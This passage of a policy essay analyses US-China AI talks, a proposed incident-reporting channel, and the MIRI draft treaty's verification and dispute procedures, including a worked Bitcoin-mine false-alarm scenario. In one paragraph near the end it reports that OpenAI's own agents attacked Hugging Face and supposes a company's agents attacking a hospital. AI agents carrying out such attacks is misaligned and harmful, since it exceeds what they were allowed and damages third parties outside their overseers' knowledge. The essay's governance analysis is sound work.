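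The governments have not settled how the channel will work. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. According to Huxiu, they also disagreed about who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, called for the November talks to define a major risk and to set which incidents each side must report and how quickly. It also called for consequences for a side that fails to report. Such rules would make the channel a commitment that each government could accuse the other of breaking.

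It is unclear whether the November round took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No separate session is known. The White House had promised another exchange "by November 2026", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), so it may have counted the leaders' conversation as that exchange.

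That conversation produced little that anyone could check. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not list any. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Outsiders cannot see how a military headquarters makes decisions. The promise may also require very little, since people took part throughout the cargo ship episode and still almost boarded the ship. In the same interview, Bessent alleged that "dangerous" Chinese models had played a role in cyberattacks and called America's technological lead the best defence.

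The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools that would let developers and governments jointly pace AI development. Each side would need to check that the other was keeping to the agreed pace.

### What inspectors could check

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what a treaty limits. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, cite two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. The INF Treaty banned one of them, the SS-20, and inspectors distinguished it from the other by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can yet show that an AI model is dangerous. Researchers can study a model's inner workings, but their methods do not produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

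Most proposals therefore concentrate on the chips that developers use to train and run models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declarations about its computing are true and complete. To confirm that they are true, inspectors would check that the developer trained its model in the way it described and that the model's test results are genuine. To confirm that they are complete, inspectors would account for the time on every chip they know about and search for others. The proposals cover only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

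Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could begin locating chips almost immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. Later, chips could report their own locations, which inspectors could confirm by timing the chips' replies to servers around the world. This would reveal less about the site than inspections, but it depends on keeping a secret key inside each chip safe from tampering.

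Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced AI chips and a hidden building may be hard to find. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could compare chip makers' and distributors' sales records with what each country had declared. A discrepancy might mean that someone had hidden chips, or only that a reseller had kept poor records.

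Inspectors need to know how chips are being used as well as where they are. Under one proposal, a data centre would keep a register of every job, and inspectors would rerun parts of some jobs to check that the register was accurate. They would then work out whether the unexplained chip time was enough for a forbidden training run.

The MIRI draft sets a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations. In a data centre with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at half their maximum speed, a run at that limit would use about 560,000 chip-hours, or nearly 8 percent of the time available in a month. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 percent of the time, or more than 99 percent if the data centre had 100,000 chips. Crashed jobs and careless record-keeping could leave larger gaps than that at an honest company.

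Rerunning a job to verify it is difficult because a company will not hand its code and data to a rival's inspectors. The two sides would need a computer that both trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Measuring power use would reveal less about the work, but they doubt that inspectors could identify a training run from that alone.

Whistleblowing and staff interviews need no new technology, and the workforce they would cover is small. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading companies employed about 5,000 researchers, and that probably only hundreds were critical to the most advanced models. Their proposal would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. METR staff now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI under a similar private arrangement, but they answer to neither government.

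### How far to trust the checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. The table gives their assessment of each layer's readiness and weaknesses, and lists innocent events that might set off an alarm.

| Layer | How ready it is | What could cause a false alarm | What could cause a missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
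| Security features built into chips | Some already common, but not secure enough against a determined state | Faulty or incomplete logs | Insecure chips or untrustworthy suppliers |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Engineers still have to design or identify suitable ones | Traffic that does not match a badly described job | Unsolved problems in interpreting the data |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs, plus repeated jobs | Technical problems unsolved | A repeated job that gives a slightly different result | Imprecise estimates of how much work the chips did |
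| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to use | A mistaken or malicious report | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Staff interviews | Simple, with precedents | Two honest people who remember events differently | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Already in use | An ambiguous image or intercepted message | A secret that spies fail to find |

Governments could start with checks by people and add technical ones later. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in these checks, but they also think a determined state could probably defeat the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could, in less than two years, design and test one kind of secure processor that would sit beside a chip and monitor it. They expected the vast majority of methods to need years of research.

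No one can reliably estimate the false-alarm rate of equipment that hasn't been built, but a simple calculation shows why several layers help. Suppose that each of the six layers raises a false alarm about an innocent country 5 percent of the time and detects half of real violations, and that their errors are independent. If one alarm is enough for an accusation, an innocent country has a 26 percent chance of being accused. Requiring two alarms lowers that chance to about 3 percent and still catches 89 percent of violations. The benefit shrinks if the layers share a source of error.

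### The procedure in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would stop progress towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all cognitive tasks), possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which California's SB 53 applies, and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for any of these measures.

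An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. A technical body under the Council would coordinate inspections and collect information. A dispute would go through five steps:

1. A country that suspects another notifies it, the Council and the head of the technical body.
2. The accused country acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the chemical weapons convention's limit for explanations because AI changes so fast.
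3. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, it can take the case to the Council. The Council can share what it knows, ask the technical body for a study, or order a challenge inspection.
4. Once the Council orders an inspection, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Officials from another country may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year.
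5. The Council rules on the complaint. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

Protective Actions include sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing a data centre. A country can take one without waiting for the Council, but it needs "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the country should first try milder measures such as sanctions, except in an emergency or when time is short. It must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

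The draft also requires the other parties to assume that a project is aiming for superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without the technical body's authorisation. An accuser would therefore need evidence of a forbidden run, but not of the developer's intent.

Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule. The convention's inspections go ahead unless its council votes to stop them, whereas inspections under their MIRI draft need the agreement of every Council member. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself.

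### A false alarm, step by step

Suppose the treaty is in force and Chinese analysts notice a large building in Texas that is not on the list of monitored sites. Satellite images show heavy power lines and rows of cooling fans, and the owner has recently hired two engineers who used to train AI models. China suspects an undeclared training run. In fact, the building holds Bitcoin-mining machines, whose chips perform only one kind of calculation and cannot train a model.

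The table follows the case. The draft sets the deadlines for the acknowledgement, the explanation and the inspectors' entry. The other dates are invented.

| Day | What happens | How China might act before the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | China notifies the United States, the Council and the technical body | It could decide that time is short and attack the site instead of complaining |
| 1½ | The acknowledgement is due, and the United States sends it | If the message were late, China might assume a cover-up |
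| 5 | The United States explains that the site is a Bitcoin mine and supplies purchase records and electricity bills | China could dismiss records that come from the accused and impose sanctions |
| 6 | China asks the Council for an inspection | If the United States refused, China could treat the refusal as proof |
| 10 | The United States agrees, after the owner's lawyers have objected | During the four days of waiting, China could act because the draft sets no deadline for the Council |
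| 11 | Inspectors enter | Chinese officials might see trucks leaving in the last 24 hours and suspect that they carry AI chips |
| 13 | Inspectors report that they found only mining machines | China could claim that the owner removed the AI chips before day 10 |
| 15 | The Council agrees that the United States committed no violation | The case is over, unless China withholds its vote |

China could act at any stage before the ruling, but it may be most tempted to do so between days 6 and 10. By then it has made a serious accusation, heard a denial and asked for the one thing that could settle the matter. American officials may be slow to agree for ordinary reasons, such as a dispute with the owner over who pays for the interruption, but to Beijing the delay would look the same as stalling to hide evidence.

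Suppose China disables the mine with a cyberattack on day 8. It publishes the required statement and says it will stop once inspectors have cleared the site. Under the draft, the United States should not retaliate against a measured Protective Action, but American officials know that nothing prohibited was happening at the site and consider the attack unprovoked. They can ask the Council to rule that it was unjustified, but China can block the ruling. Like the tit-for-tat players, each country then believes that the other struck first.

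The inspection on day 11 would still be useful, because it would give both governments the same facts. But China would have to admit an expensive mistake, and the United States might no longer want Chinese officials on its territory.

### Whether an accuser could afford to wait

Scher and colleagues hope their timetable is "fast enough for parties to wait for rulings". They concede that no treaty can stop a country from taking action it considers necessary for its security. Whether waiting is reasonable depends on what a real violator could achieve before the ruling.

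A run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would take 10,000 H100 chips a little over two days at half speed, and 100,000 chips less than six hours. A violator could therefore finish one before its explanation was due. But companies had already completed larger runs by 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, took about four times as much computing. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low because nobody knows how large a run must be to be dangerous. A run 100 times larger would occupy 100,000 chips for about 23 days, so a 15-day procedure could catch it before it finished.

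A country that has found only a small breach can therefore safely wait. But this margin shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit in three years would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. For this reason, their treaty also bans research into better training methods, a ban they dislike but consider necessary. This is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few researchers with ordinary computers leave much less for inspectors to find.

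Another worry is that keeping AI chips would let a country break the treaty openly and race ahead before others could respond. Scher and colleagues agree that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be safer, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and it relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

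### Secrets, judges and bad faith

Inspections could expose trade and military secrets. Under the draft, inspectors may pass on only what matters to the treaty and may not take data away from a training site. But a developer that wants approval for a medium-sized run must let the technical body see all its training code and data, and the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives. A French company could reasonably fear that its methods would reach its American and Chinese competitors.

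Scher and colleagues list leaks among the costs of their plan and argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse. Baker and colleagues' more practical answer is to build devices that check a claim without revealing the underlying data, but these are among the least ready of the six layers. Until they exist, governments would have to rely on something like the Chemical Weapons Convention's managed access, which lets a host cover equipment and restrict where inspectors go. The draft mentions no such right and no exception for military sites. In practice, only the United States and China could protect their secrets by vetoing an inspection.

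The draft also lacks a neutral judge. In the Texas case, the accuser and the accused are the only two members of the Council. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects where power lies, and they think a small Council could act faster. They also expect both governments to trust only their own analysis, so each would run its own verification effort alongside the technical body's. That may be realistic, but it gives the two governments separate conclusions and no way to choose between them. The procedure would also work best against the countries that matter least, since Washington and Beijing could agree to inspect anyone else.

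Expertise is scarce as well. If only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models, many of the best-qualified inspectors will have worked for the companies they inspect or for those companies' rivals. Requiring both sides to approve each inspector helps reduce bias. Under the draft, the technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors so that the parties don't have to argue over names during a crisis.

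The Council could fix much of this by agreeing in advance that an inspection goes ahead unless both members object. Neither member could then protect itself with a veto, though each might hesitate to sign a treaty without one. A deadline for the Council's decisions would also help, because an accuser who knows that inspectors will enter on a certain date has a reason to wait.

A government might also make accusations it does not believe, to learn a rival's secrets or disrupt its work. The limit of 20 inspections a year and the requirement for "credible information" give some protection. The accused can complain about a misuse of Protective Actions, but the draft, unlike the chemical convention, sets no penalty for a groundless accusation. Scher and colleagues argue for writing down the rules for Protective Actions, since governments would consider such attacks anyway and written rules can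 limit them. Even so, the treaty would give a government looking for a pretext to strike a list of permitted methods and a promise that others would not retaliate.

The proposed agreement would make a pretext for leaving less useful by restricting withdrawal. A country must give 12 months' notice, twice what the INF Treaty required. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it remains subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such barriers may fail, as they did with North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

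### Starting with incident reports

The alternative is to start with something closer to what the United States and China agreed in September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get used to talking before an emergency forces them to. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for arms control on AI, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. They recommend confidence-building measures, which make each side's conduct easier to understand without limiting it.

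Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their treaty, which they call a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two governments would first make joint declarations, such as a promise not to be the first to attack power grids or hospitals with AI. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential lists of their most consequential AI systems once a year, and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps.

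Incident reports have an advantage over inspections because the country with the best information volunteers it, so nobody has to search a building or reveal how a satellite works. Countries can also use a reporting channel to ask questions. In the Texas case, Chinese officials could have asked about the building before making a formal accusation, and the United States could have shown them around without conceding that it was under suspicion. Advance notice of large training runs would also help, since each side would have an explanation for the other's power lines before seeing them.

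Reporting can still produce disputes, because a government cannot report an incident it does not know about. Even OpenAI was late to learn of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. If a Chinese company's agents did the same to an American hospital and the Chinese government found out a month later, the US government might think China had concealed the attack. The Chinese commentary proposed penalties for failing to report, which would make such disputes worse unless governments that reported late but honestly were exempt. The penalties could also discourage a government from admitting an incident it had missed.

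The more serious objection is that incident reports do not limit what anyone builds. Both governments could report every accident promptly while their companies built the systems that Scher and colleagues want to prevent. Downs and colleagues would call such an agreement shallow. Scher and colleagues also warn against delay, because chips become harder to find as their number grows, and governments that see AI as a source of military power may start building secret data centres.

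These objections count more against stopping at incident reports than against starting with them. A treaty like MIRI's would need officials who know whom to call, shared definitions of a serious incident, and some experience of clearing up a false alarm. The two governments could develop all of these without giving up any chips. They have not yet said who will answer messages on the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
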